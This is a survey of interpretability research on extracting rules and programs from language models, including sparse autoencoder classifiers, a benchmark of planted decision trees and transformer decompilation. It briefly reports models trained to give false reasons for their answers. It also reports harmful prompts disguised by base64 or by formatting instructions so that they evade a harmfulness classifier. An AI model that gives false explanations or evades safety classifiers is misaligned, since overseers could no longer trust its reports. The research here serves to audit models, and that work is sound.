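There is much more evidence on latents as inputs to linear classifiers than to decision trees. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network, but only logistic regression on the latents.

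They then asked whether latents would help someone who picks the best method for each task using validation data. With plenty of data, that person would choose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. Latents also gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some training labels were wrong. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, latents often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

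Some earlier results had been more favourable to latents. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that latents beat both hidden states and word counts on safety-related tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the competing classifiers on activations read only a single token. In their own tests, letting the latents draw on every token raised their share of wins from 2.2% of tasks to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the classifiers on activations were also given a good way to combine tokens.

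For rule extraction, how much accuracy a few readable variables can preserve matters more than whether they beat an opaque classifier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same 113 tasks on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers using one latent averaged 76.3% accuracy, and those using five averaged 80.0%. So a single latent often carries much of the information a small classifier can use, and four more add little.

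The autoencoder's dictionary loses some information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Linear classifiers trained directly on those activations detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The loss on a real model's activations may be larger or smaller, and it can't be measured this way because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

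These studies mostly test how well latents predict the correct answer to a task. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) instead trained an autoencoder to find 20 latents from which a small classifier could predict the language model's own label. They tested seven models on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. When they replaced a model's activations with a reconstruction from those 20 latents, the model's prediction stayed the same for 96% to 98% of texts, depending on the model. With a standard autoencoder limited to 20 latents, the range was 89% to 98%.

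Le Bail and colleagues also removed latents one at a time. This changed the prediction on 10% to 18% of the texts where the removed latent was active, so the latents influence the model's decision. But they did not fit a tree, and the model's remaining layers turned the reconstruction into a label. We don't know whether a small tree over the 20 latents would be equally faithful.

### When a general latent stays silent

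Trees are vulnerable to two common faults in dictionaries. The first is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. If an "animal" latent splits into latents for 20 equally common kinds of animal, a test on any one of them detects only 5% of the animals, so a tree needs a chain of 20 tests to determine whether a message mentions an animal. The Facebook likes had the same coverage problem.

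The second is feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general latent on some of the inputs that the general one should cover. Suppose a model represents "my dog" as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs a total activity of 2 to reconstruct this vector. A single latent that points halfway between them can do so with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, and training favours this solution because it penalises total activity. The "animal" latent must then stay off for dogs, since the reconstruction would otherwise contain too much "animal".

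In a two-level tree for the landlord's messages, the root tests whether the "animal" latent is active. If it isn't, the tree outputs "not a pet request". If it is, the second node tests the "asking permission" latent, and the tree outputs "pet request" only if that latent is active too.

| Message | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Asking permission" | Model's decision | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
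| May I keep a parrot? | on | off | on | Pet request | Pet request |
| A parrot is making noise next door. | on | off | off | Not a pet request | Not a pet request |
| May I keep a dog? | off | on | on | Pet request | Not a pet request |

The last message takes the wrong branch at the root, so the tree never tests whether the tenant is asking for permission. If the model flags 100 of 1,000 messages, 40 of them about dogs, and the tree gets only those 40 wrong, its fidelity is still 96%. The label probably wouldn't show the problem either, for the same reason that activating examples don't show absence rules.

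The learner can repair the tree by testing "dog" on the branch where "animal" is off, followed by a second copy of the "asking permission" test. If cats and rabbits are absorbed as well, each adds another two tests. Putting "asking permission" at the root avoids the copies, but each absorbed animal still needs its own test. A weighted sum handles absorption more easily because it can give "dog" the same weight as "animal". This could be one reason logistic regression did better than trees in Bricken and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test for absorption.

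### Labels, pooling and missing information

A tree can also take the right branch using a latent whose label misstates what it detects. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that almost perfectly separated Italian items from others but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent distinguished AI-written text from human text well but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

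Labels also often omit conditions on when a latent fires. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had language models turn the labels of some latents into search patterns, then compared the patterns with the latents' activations. In this informal check, about half the labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Their example is a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the test texts follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score despite omitting that condition.

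The language of the text can be one of these unstated conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate at all on the French translation. This does not happen with every latent. In Bricken and colleagues' work on bioweapons, logistic regression did better over many latents than over raw activations on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in base64. The chance that the classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations.

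Pooling creates different errors. Taking each latent's maximum over a text records that it was active but not where. "The landlord will pay and the tenant will repair the roof" may therefore look much like the same sentence with the roles reversed, unless the model has latents that encode who does what. Longer texts also produce more false activations. If a latent activates wrongly on one token in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a 1,000-token text.

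The *GateWatch* results fit this account. The five-gate rules beat logistic regression on latents by 2.6 points on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spam and sentiment. They trailed it by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that depend on relations, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. The logistic regression read only the last token, so the model had evidently gathered some information about these relations there, and a few yes/no facts from across the text did not capture it as well.

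Some of the information needed for a decision may be missing from the latents. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that their autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as a classifier trained on the latents. They did not investigate why, but suggest that the penalty on total activity makes latents activate too weakly, which would leave traces of every latent in the unreconstructed part. Even when the reconstruction error is small, a tree over the latents may therefore lack some of the information about a text that is in the model's activations.

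### Hierarchies of latents

Several groups have tried to reduce absorption by building a hierarchy into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows a child latent to be active only when its parent is. If "dog" is a child of "animal", both must be active on "May I keep a dog?", so the landlord's tree takes the correct branch.

The right parents are hard to find. Earlier work looked for pairs in which the parent is active nearly every time the child is. Cao and colleagues show that this method can pick spurious parents. In one case, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on the same tokens. Another apparent parent was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning.

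They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the child's concept and use its weights as an estimate of the concept's true direction, d*. The score for a pair is

min(similarity of d* to the child's direction, similarity of d* to the parent's direction).

A pair scores highly only if both latents point towards the concept. For "dog", the "animal" latent should supply part of the direction and the "dog" latent should refine it. The political latent fails this test because its supposed parent has little in common with politics. Training encourages good pairs by requiring the upper levels of the hierarchy to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own, before the lower levels add detail. Cao and colleagues report that their autoencoder finds more coherent pairs than earlier autoencoders and does about as well or better on absorption.

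Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that a tree allows each latent only one parent. "Guide dog" belongs under both "dog" and "help for blind people", so placing it under only one leaves out part of its meaning. Their method can give a latent no parents, one or several. It compares whole sets of parents rather than adding links one at a time, and requires the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve together. On artificial data with a known structure, it recovered every set of parents exactly.

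A hierarchy of concepts, however, differs from a decision tree. Its links mean that one concept is a kind of another, as a dog is a kind of animal, and a message can activate concepts in many branches at once. In a decision tree, each link is the outcome of a test, and each message follows exactly one path. "Asking permission" can therefore come below "animal" in the landlord's tree although it isn't a kind of animal, and it can appear at several nodes. The hierarchy could supply better variables for a tree, but it doesn't specify which messages the model will flag, so someone still has to learn the decisions.

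### What the tree explains

A classifier trained on correct labels can be useful without describing the model whose latents it uses. Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to detect AI-written text, and it had an F1 of 75% on one set of unfamiliar texts. Logistic regression on this detector's latents, using only those whose descriptions had scored well, also reached 75%. Using latents from the original Gemma-2-2B instead, with an autoencoder adapted to the training texts, raised the score to 92%. That classifier can't be a faithful account of the fine-tuned model, which makes many more mistakes. The first regression matched the fine-tuned model's score, but the two may still disagree on individual texts.

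If the tree itself is the detector, as in *GateWatch*, an auditor can see every test that led from a message's latents to its label, and may find that the tree relies on something irrelevant. Bricken and colleagues found this kind of problem in their logistic regression, which treated instructions for formatting an academic paper as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. A separate classifier on raw activations failed in the same way.

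The latents still need an explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, testing whether a latent is active means comparing a weighted sum of 3,584 activations with a threshold. Each node is therefore an oblique split over thousands of unnamed activations, and the reader has to rely on the latent's label to know what the node tests. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, one label from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is "IOCs and files". IOC probably stands for "indicator of compromise", a sign that someone has broken into a computer system, but the reader can't tell from the label which signs activate the latent.

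That dictionary reads layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. By then, the model may already have identified a message as a threat, so a tree that tests a "threat" latent would leave most of the recognition unexplained. Reading an earlier layer would leave less computation unexplained, but the latents there may be further from the final decision and less reliable. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations of Llama 3 8B with an autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time, and found that reconstructions at later layers preserved its predictions better. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

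## Recovering a known decision tree planted in a language model

When a tree over latents has low fidelity, we usually can't tell whether the method missed a good tree or no small tree would have worked. Researchers can settle this by training a language model to follow a tree they chose. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 models in *Pando*, then tested whether interpretability tools help recover the tree from ten of a model's answers. Most of the tools didn't help, even though the setting mostly removes the three proposed obstacles, because the split variables have names, the trees have at most 16 leaves, and each variable means the same thing in every input.

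### Planting the trees

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on three narrow tasks: deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a situation involves a policy violation. In the car task, the model reads a sentence or two describing a car by ten fields and answers yes or no. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition (new or used) each have two possible values. Year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price are numbers.

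To make a tree of depth d, the researchers picked d fields at random and built a full tree in which every path tests each of those fields once. A depth-2 tree might first test whether the car is used, then compare the price with $40,000 for used cars and $60,000 for new ones. A depth-4 tree has 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves. The answers at the leaves are random, except that between 40% and 60% of inputs must get a yes. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings and kept only models whose answers matched the tree's on more than 95% of validation inputs.

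A third of the models learned to answer without explanation, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason based on fields that the real tree never tests. The purpose was to separate what a tool reads inside a model from what the model will say if someone asks. Suppose an auditor already has some of a model's answers and its explanation, and I is the information (in nats) that a tool's output adds about the answer to a new input. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

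√(I / 2).

When I is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most five percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

The test for each model uses 100 inputs, half of which have the answer yes. GPT-5.1 sees ten of these inputs, picked at random, along with the model's answers and usually one tool's output on those ten. It writes a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The score is the rule's fidelity, or how often it matches the model on those 90. This equals its accuracy, or how often it matches the tree, because the model and its tree agree on all 100 inputs.

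### What ten answers were enough to recover

The table averages results over the three tasks for the models that learned no explanation. The gradient method and relevance patching (RelP) estimate how much each field affects the answer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show which words score highest there. The SAE method lists the latents that most influence the answer, with their labels, and circuit tracing gives a graph of transcoder latents. "Asking why" starts the model's reply with its own answer and "because", then lets it continue.

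Two methods don't need a language model to write a rule. The tree search samples 200,000 trees, keeps those that match all ten answers, and predicts by a vote among them. Nearest neighbour copies the answer for the most similar of the ten inputs. The last two columns give F1 scores for naming the fields that the planted tree uses.

| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy, all depths | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Field F1, all depths | Field F1, depth 4 |
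|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 78.4% | 56.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| Tree search | 77.1% | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| Asking why | 76.4% | 97.0% | 87.1% | 64.2% | 57.3% | 65.7% | 40.9% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 61.6% | 34.0% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 38.0% |
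| Logit lens | 74.6% | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 62.1% | 32.3% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 37.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 72.8% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 59.0% | – | – |

RelP adds 4.7 points to what GPT-5.1 gets from the ten answers alone, while SAE latents and circuit tracing add nothing. The 90% margins of error on the overall averages are mostly about two points. The tree search, which doesn't look inside the model, does better than every tool except the two gradient methods, but it has the advantage that it is given that the rule is a tree of depth four or less. On the models that give false reasons, it does about as well as RelP (78.5% against 78.7%).

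Asking the model to explain its answers worked best, with 81.8% accuracy, when the model had learned to give true reasons. When it had learned to give false reasons, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% that GPT-5.1 reached from the answers alone.

At depth 4, all methods score between 57% and 61%, and only RelP does better than nearest neighbour. The methods still differ clearly in their field scores, but a rule that named all ten fields would have an F1 of about 57% at depth 4, as good as RelP's. Precision is better evidence, because 81% of the fields named in the RelP rules belonged to the tree, compared with about 40% if fields were named at random. RelP thus helps GPT-5.1 avoid irrelevant fields, but the rules included only 46% of the tree's fields, and GPT-5.1 also has to find the thresholds.

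Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve on these methods, and it tested 78 versions in about 25 hours. The best reached 82.7% on the car task, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and still relied on RelP for information about the model's internals. Versions that used SAE latents, attention weights or hidden activations didn't help. For one depth-3 tree over colour, horsepower and drivetrain, the best version produced the rule "yes if the car is white and has front-wheel drive", which omits horsepower and was right on 75% of the held-out inputs.

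### Which fields matter and which are merely present

A gradient measures how much the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues add up the sizes of these effects over each field's tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next.

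One of the models outputs yes exactly when the car is used. For a used white BMW from 2016, RelP scored condition 7.85, price 6.82, year 4.80 and colour 0.91, so it ranked the right field first, though narrowly. The SAE method was much less informative. The most influential latents in the last layer had labels about artistic expressions and legal standards. Another version kept only latents whose labels contained words related to cars. Some of those labels mentioned a car's condition, but others mentioned the BMW brand, car models and safety features. Every input describes all ten fields, so a latent for BMW can be active whether or not the model uses the brand to decide.

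To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score each two-valued field on the 80 car models without explanations. They then measured how much of the variation in those scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the planted tree used the field.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the tree uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
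| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, most active | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, active here but rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

They conclude that gradients track the decision, while most other tools track the model's representation of the task. The results support this well for RelP and the logit lens. RelP scores a field higher in a model that uses it than in one that doesn't about 90% of the time. The SAE methods do so about 50% of the time, which is chance.

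The account fits the SAE method in the main comparison less well. That method ranks latents by gradient, and its scores don't depend on the field or on whether the tree uses that field. Zhong and colleagues scored SAE methods by how often the latents' labels mention a field, and these latents' labels hardly ever do, so the latents could carry useful information that their labels don't describe. For circuit tracing, there are no scores by field. The researchers had to filter its output and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, so GPT-5.1 may have struggled to find the useful parts.

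The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma-2, before any model had learned a tree, so they may have no latent for the tree's tests. One of the researchers writes in a personal recap, *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, that the team did not retrain these tools because of the cost and to keep the comparison fair. They also worried that training an autoencoder on relevant data would reveal more of the model's answers. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, made little difference.

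### The limit set by ten queries

Ten answers are very few for a depth-4 tree. Suppose an auditor already knew all 15 tests and only had to learn the answers at 16 equally common leaves. Ten random queries would reach between seven and eight leaves on average, and by guessing the rest the auditor would be right about 74% of the time. The same calculation gives 87% for depth 3 and 97% for depth 2. GPT-5.1 also had to discover the fields and thresholds, so its much worse results on the deeper trees are not surprising.

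But the rules GPT-5.1 wrote also did worse than a rule that tests a single field could have done. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for the best single-field rule for each of 80 car models. At depth 4, these rules averaged 70.5% accuracy, about ten points above the RelP result. Wang and colleagues chose each rule after seeing all 100 answers, so an auditor with ten answers could not reliably find it. Still, the comparison shows that the size of the tree was not the only difficulty.

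Single-field rules do well partly because the random leaf answers make many trees simpler than their depth suggests. If both leaves below a test have the same answer, the test has no effect. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a single field was enough to reproduce 10 of the 20 depth-2 trees and two of the 20 depth-3 trees. One depth-3 tree depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods they ran recovered it perfectly.

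Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of queries from three to 50. With three queries, RelP scored about ten points higher than using the answers alone, and this lead shrank as every method improved with more queries. They did not test extraction with unlimited queries, the setting Trepan was built for. They count a field as mattering if resampling it 10,000 times, with the others held fixed, changes the answer more than 1% of the time. An auditor with unrestricted access to a model could run the same test, then search for the thresholds. With ten named variables and at most 16 leaves, ordinary query-based extraction would probably recover most of these trees. The low scores at depth 4 therefore don't show that such trees are hard to extract from a language model.

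A recovered tree also would not show how the model reaches its answers. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as explicit trees. Each model's answers match a small tree on one kind of prompt because they trained it that way, so the match does not show whether a small tree can describe an ordinary language model's behaviour.

### A later re-run

Wang and colleagues reran nine of the methods on 80 of the released car models and found that results for a single model can be very noisy. In five runs of the RelP method on a depth-3 tree over fuel economy, interior and horsepower, accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule nearly every time. All five runs on a depth-1 tree were perfect. Averages over many models, like those in the main table, are much less sensitive to this noise.

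Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had damaged the models. On a standard test of chat quality, the released models reached about 86% of the original Gemma's score. They retrained all 80 models on the same trees with a different method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the figure rose to about 94%. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result may depend partly on how Zhong and colleagues trained their models. Most of the other tools showed no clear relationship of this kind.

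Wang and colleagues first found that nearly every method worked better on the more capable of the released models. This was true even of GPT-5.1 with ten answers and no tool, although a released model's general abilities can't affect ten answers that all follow the tree. The correlation arose because simpler trees did less damage to the models during training and were also easier to recover. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well a single field could reproduce each tree.

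*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes as unclear whether gains on implanted behaviour carry over to behaviour that models acquire naturally. The recap includes a similar caution about RelP and treats the negative results as more trustworthy than the positive ones. Each field in these inputs has its own words, so an auditor can score a field by adding up the scores of its words. But if a decision depends on whether a message is sarcastic, there may be no particular words whose scores an auditor could add up.

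## Turning trained transformers into programs

Unlike the models in *Pando*, a transformer trained in the usual way might compute a function that has a short program but no small tree. For example, a program can find the most common letter in a text by counting each letter and outputting the one with the largest count. A tree that tests one position at a time would grow exponentially with the length of the text, and it would need new branches to handle any longer text.

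A program stays short because it can compute a value once, name it and reuse it. One instruction can also apply to every position in a text, so the same program works for ten letters or ten thousand. To keep counts, a finite automaton would need a separate state for every possible combination of them.

### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. This RASP program reverses a text:

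```
mirror = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
output = aggregate(mirror, tokens)
```

Here `indices` numbers the positions from zero. The first line makes each position select the position equally far from the other end. In "hey", position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. The second line collects the tokens at the selected positions, which gives "yeh". If a position selects several others, `aggregate` averages their values.

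Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head. RASP also has operations that act on each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. It has no loops that run until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Learning such a program would explain good performance on long inputs, but that performance doesn't prove that the transformer learned one. Checking this requires recovering the program from the weights.

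### An exact translation with 16 million lines

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn small transformers built like GPT-2 into programs. They translate the transformer into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention as real transformers do, and then simplify the resulting program.

A transformer of this kind begins by adding two vectors at each position, one for the token and one for the position, which D-RASP keeps as separate variables. Multiplying out an attention head's raw score, as in the rules for GPT-2 small, gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. The head then produces two new variables, an average of the tokens it attends to and an average of their positions. A feedforward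 layer becomes a function of all the variables so far. Repeating this for every layer gives a program with the same outputs as the transformer.

Transformers also rescale each vector according to how widely its numbers vary, a step called layer normalisation. The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace this step.

The program is much easier to interpret than the exact decision tree of a ReLU network, because many of its variables refer to tokens and positions instead of sums over hidden units. But it grows exponentially with the number of layers, since every path through the network gets its own variable. If each layer has four heads and each feedforward layer is split into functions of one variable, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers increase it from 2 to 20,000. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables available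 to it. The program for a one-layer model has 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer model has 16,201,616. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection inside the transformer and train the gates to minimise

difference from the original model's output + λ × (number of connections kept).

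When a gate closes, a constant replaces the connection's value. The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the text. The method first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then separates the remaining connections into individual paths, and finally prunes pairs of queries and keys. A larger λ gives a shorter but usually less faithful program.

They then try to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations from a library, such as "select the same token" or "select the previous position". In the published programs, this worked for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of the feedforward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps or sample inputs and outputs. A program can therefore be harder to read than its line count suggests.

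Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict form of fidelity for tasks with long outputs, because every scored token has to match. A program that made independent errors on 0.1% of tokens would match a 100-token output only about 90% of the time.

### Which models decompiled

The transformers had one, two or four layers, and each learned one task. Eleven tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting or copying. In the other 17, the model had to predict which symbols could come next in a string from a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table shows the result for the model that did best on long inputs. A model "works" on long inputs if it gets at least 90% of the longest ones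 right.

| Tasks | Works on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Fails on long inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs are very short. For finding the most frequent token, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to three lines. With clearer names, they are:

```
shares = aggregate(everything, token)
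scores = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line gives every position equal attention, which computes each token's share of the text. In "b a b c b", these shares are 20% for "a", 60% for "b" and 20% for "c", ignoring the markers at the start and end. The second line uses the shares as output scores, so "b" gets the highest score. A reader can see why this works for texts of any length.

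The program for copying a list in which no number repeats is also easy to follow. It labels each position with the number before it. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the model has already written 7, 3. The program looks for the position labelled 3, finds the 9 there and outputs it. This is an induction head, which the method recovered without being set up to look for one. A circuit for the same task would usually describe connections between particular positions in a particular kind of prompt, while the program covers them all with one instruction.

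For brackets nested up to four deep, the program has to recover counts from averages. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start-of-text marker. There is only one start marker, so dividing the other shares by its share gives their counts. The program allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open.

### Why models that fail on long inputs resist decompilation

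The models that failed on long inputs did not decompile, which Huang and colleagues interpret as evidence that such models rely on heuristics that cannot be written as a short program. The pattern is strong but has exceptions. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the second column, they also trained ten models with different random starting weights. Of these 80 models, 56 worked on long inputs and 56 decompiled, but these were not all the same models. In a harder copying task, all ten worked on long inputs but only seven decompiled. In a task that interleaves three majority votes, none worked on long inputs but two decompiled.

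Part of the pattern may also come from the test. The program has to match the transformer's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and erratic mistakes are hard to reproduce with a short program. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and compared each with its program on short inputs only. The method then found simple programs for three of them but still failed on the other three, so it can fail even when a network solves a task almost perfectly within its training range.

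Failure also doesn't prove that no short program exists. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, where replacing the layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. For five formal languages, a model worked on long inputs but the method failed to decompile it, each time at this step. Either those models use layer normalisation as part of their algorithm, or the method misses programs that exist.

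### Could this work for language models?

Huang and colleagues did not try the method on a language model. They doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied and include both grammar and knowledge about the world. But a language model might contain small programs for particular tasks. They give induction heads as a likely example and leave the search for others to future work.

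They consider the exponential size of the initial program manageable, since pruning in stages avoids writing it out. This has been shown only for models with up to four layers. Their method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most modern language models do not use.

Vocabulary size would be another difficulty. The sorting task has 150 numbers, so a table that relates every number to every other has 22,500 entries and fits in a heatmap. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the same table would have about 2.5 billion entries. A person could read it only if most of it followed a simple pattern. Some of it probably does, but word meanings are much less regular than the order of numbers.

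Hayes and colleagues came closest to turning real language models into programs, by replacing individual attention heads with Python programs. But for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. The programs therefore seem to capture patterns that many heads share more than what is distinctive about each head.

### Training a network to be readable

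Extraction is easier if the network's design prevents it from learning anything unreadable. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a Discrete Transformer. Each of its variables is a single number, and each layer appends its results to the list of variables instead of adding them to a shared vector, which leaves little room for superposition. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and a small feedforward unit usually reads just two numbers and outputs one.

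At the start of training, each choice of what to read is a weighted mixture of all the options. Zhang and colleagues gradually lower a setting called the temperature, which moves nearly all the weight onto one option. They then check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feedforward unit, a program searches for a formula that reproduces the unit's outputs. They assemble these pieces into Python code, working backwards from the final output.

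One task is to output 1 if the current bit x differs from the previous bit p, and 0 otherwise. The extracted code contains untidy coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56, but after simplification and rounding it becomes

x + p − 2xp.

This is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1.

The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers and made small errors on five tasks with continuous answers. They were only 67% accurate on dividing by three and 2% accurate on a physics task about magnetism. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the benchmark favours their method.

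These results show that a transformer can learn some algorithms in a form that converts to code, but they don't show what an ordinary transformer has learned. A network's design affects which algorithm it learns for a given task. When asked for the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally calculated it with a feedforward unit, but when Zhang and colleagues removed those units, it learned to select the larger number with attention. Code extracted from a readable network is therefore a poor guide to how a separate, ordinary network does the same task.

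The restrictions also limit what the network can compute. Because each head copies from one position and each unit takes only a few numbers as input, combining information from many positions may require more layers as the text gets longer. An ordinary attention head can average over the whole text at once, as the three-line program above does.

### AI models that read weights

Capable AI models offer another way to decompile a network, since they can study its weights much as a programmer studies unfamiliar code. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without training them. It could also identify which game a trained network played by examining its weights.

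Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began testing these results the next day. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to turn a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout into Python. The models had the weights, the rules and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

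Both models finished within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and had the same average score over 1,000 games. Two of the network's units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The bricks have no effect on the network's moves. Both models could also reproduce the network's outputs without any information about the game.

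This network was unusually easy to decompile. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The nonzero weights have a median size of 10 and reach 1,000, so the units in its second layer act as on/off switches. By contrast, a network trained for Breakout by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to the score, has nearly all nonzero weights. Their median size is 0.08, and all are smaller than 9.

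Goworek and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train networks on three games not in the original study. They then asked Astra to describe each game from the weights alone, with three attempts per game and no tools.

- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action to whack it.
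- **A falling asteroid that must hit a spaceship while dodging its bullets.** Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but never noticed that the ship fires the hazards. It called the game Frogger every time.
- **A shooter confined to the middle row.** In one attempt, Astra worked out that "up" and "down" fire shots, with 64% confidence. In the other two, it thought the targets were things to catch.

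Astra thus recovered the layout of the games but missed most of the mechanics. The layout is fairly easy to find because each input to these networks represents one kind of object on one square of the board. If an object never appears on a square, the weights for that input keep their small initial values, so a heatmap of the first layer shows where each kind of object appears. How the network uses this information depends on the combined effect of many small weights in later layers.

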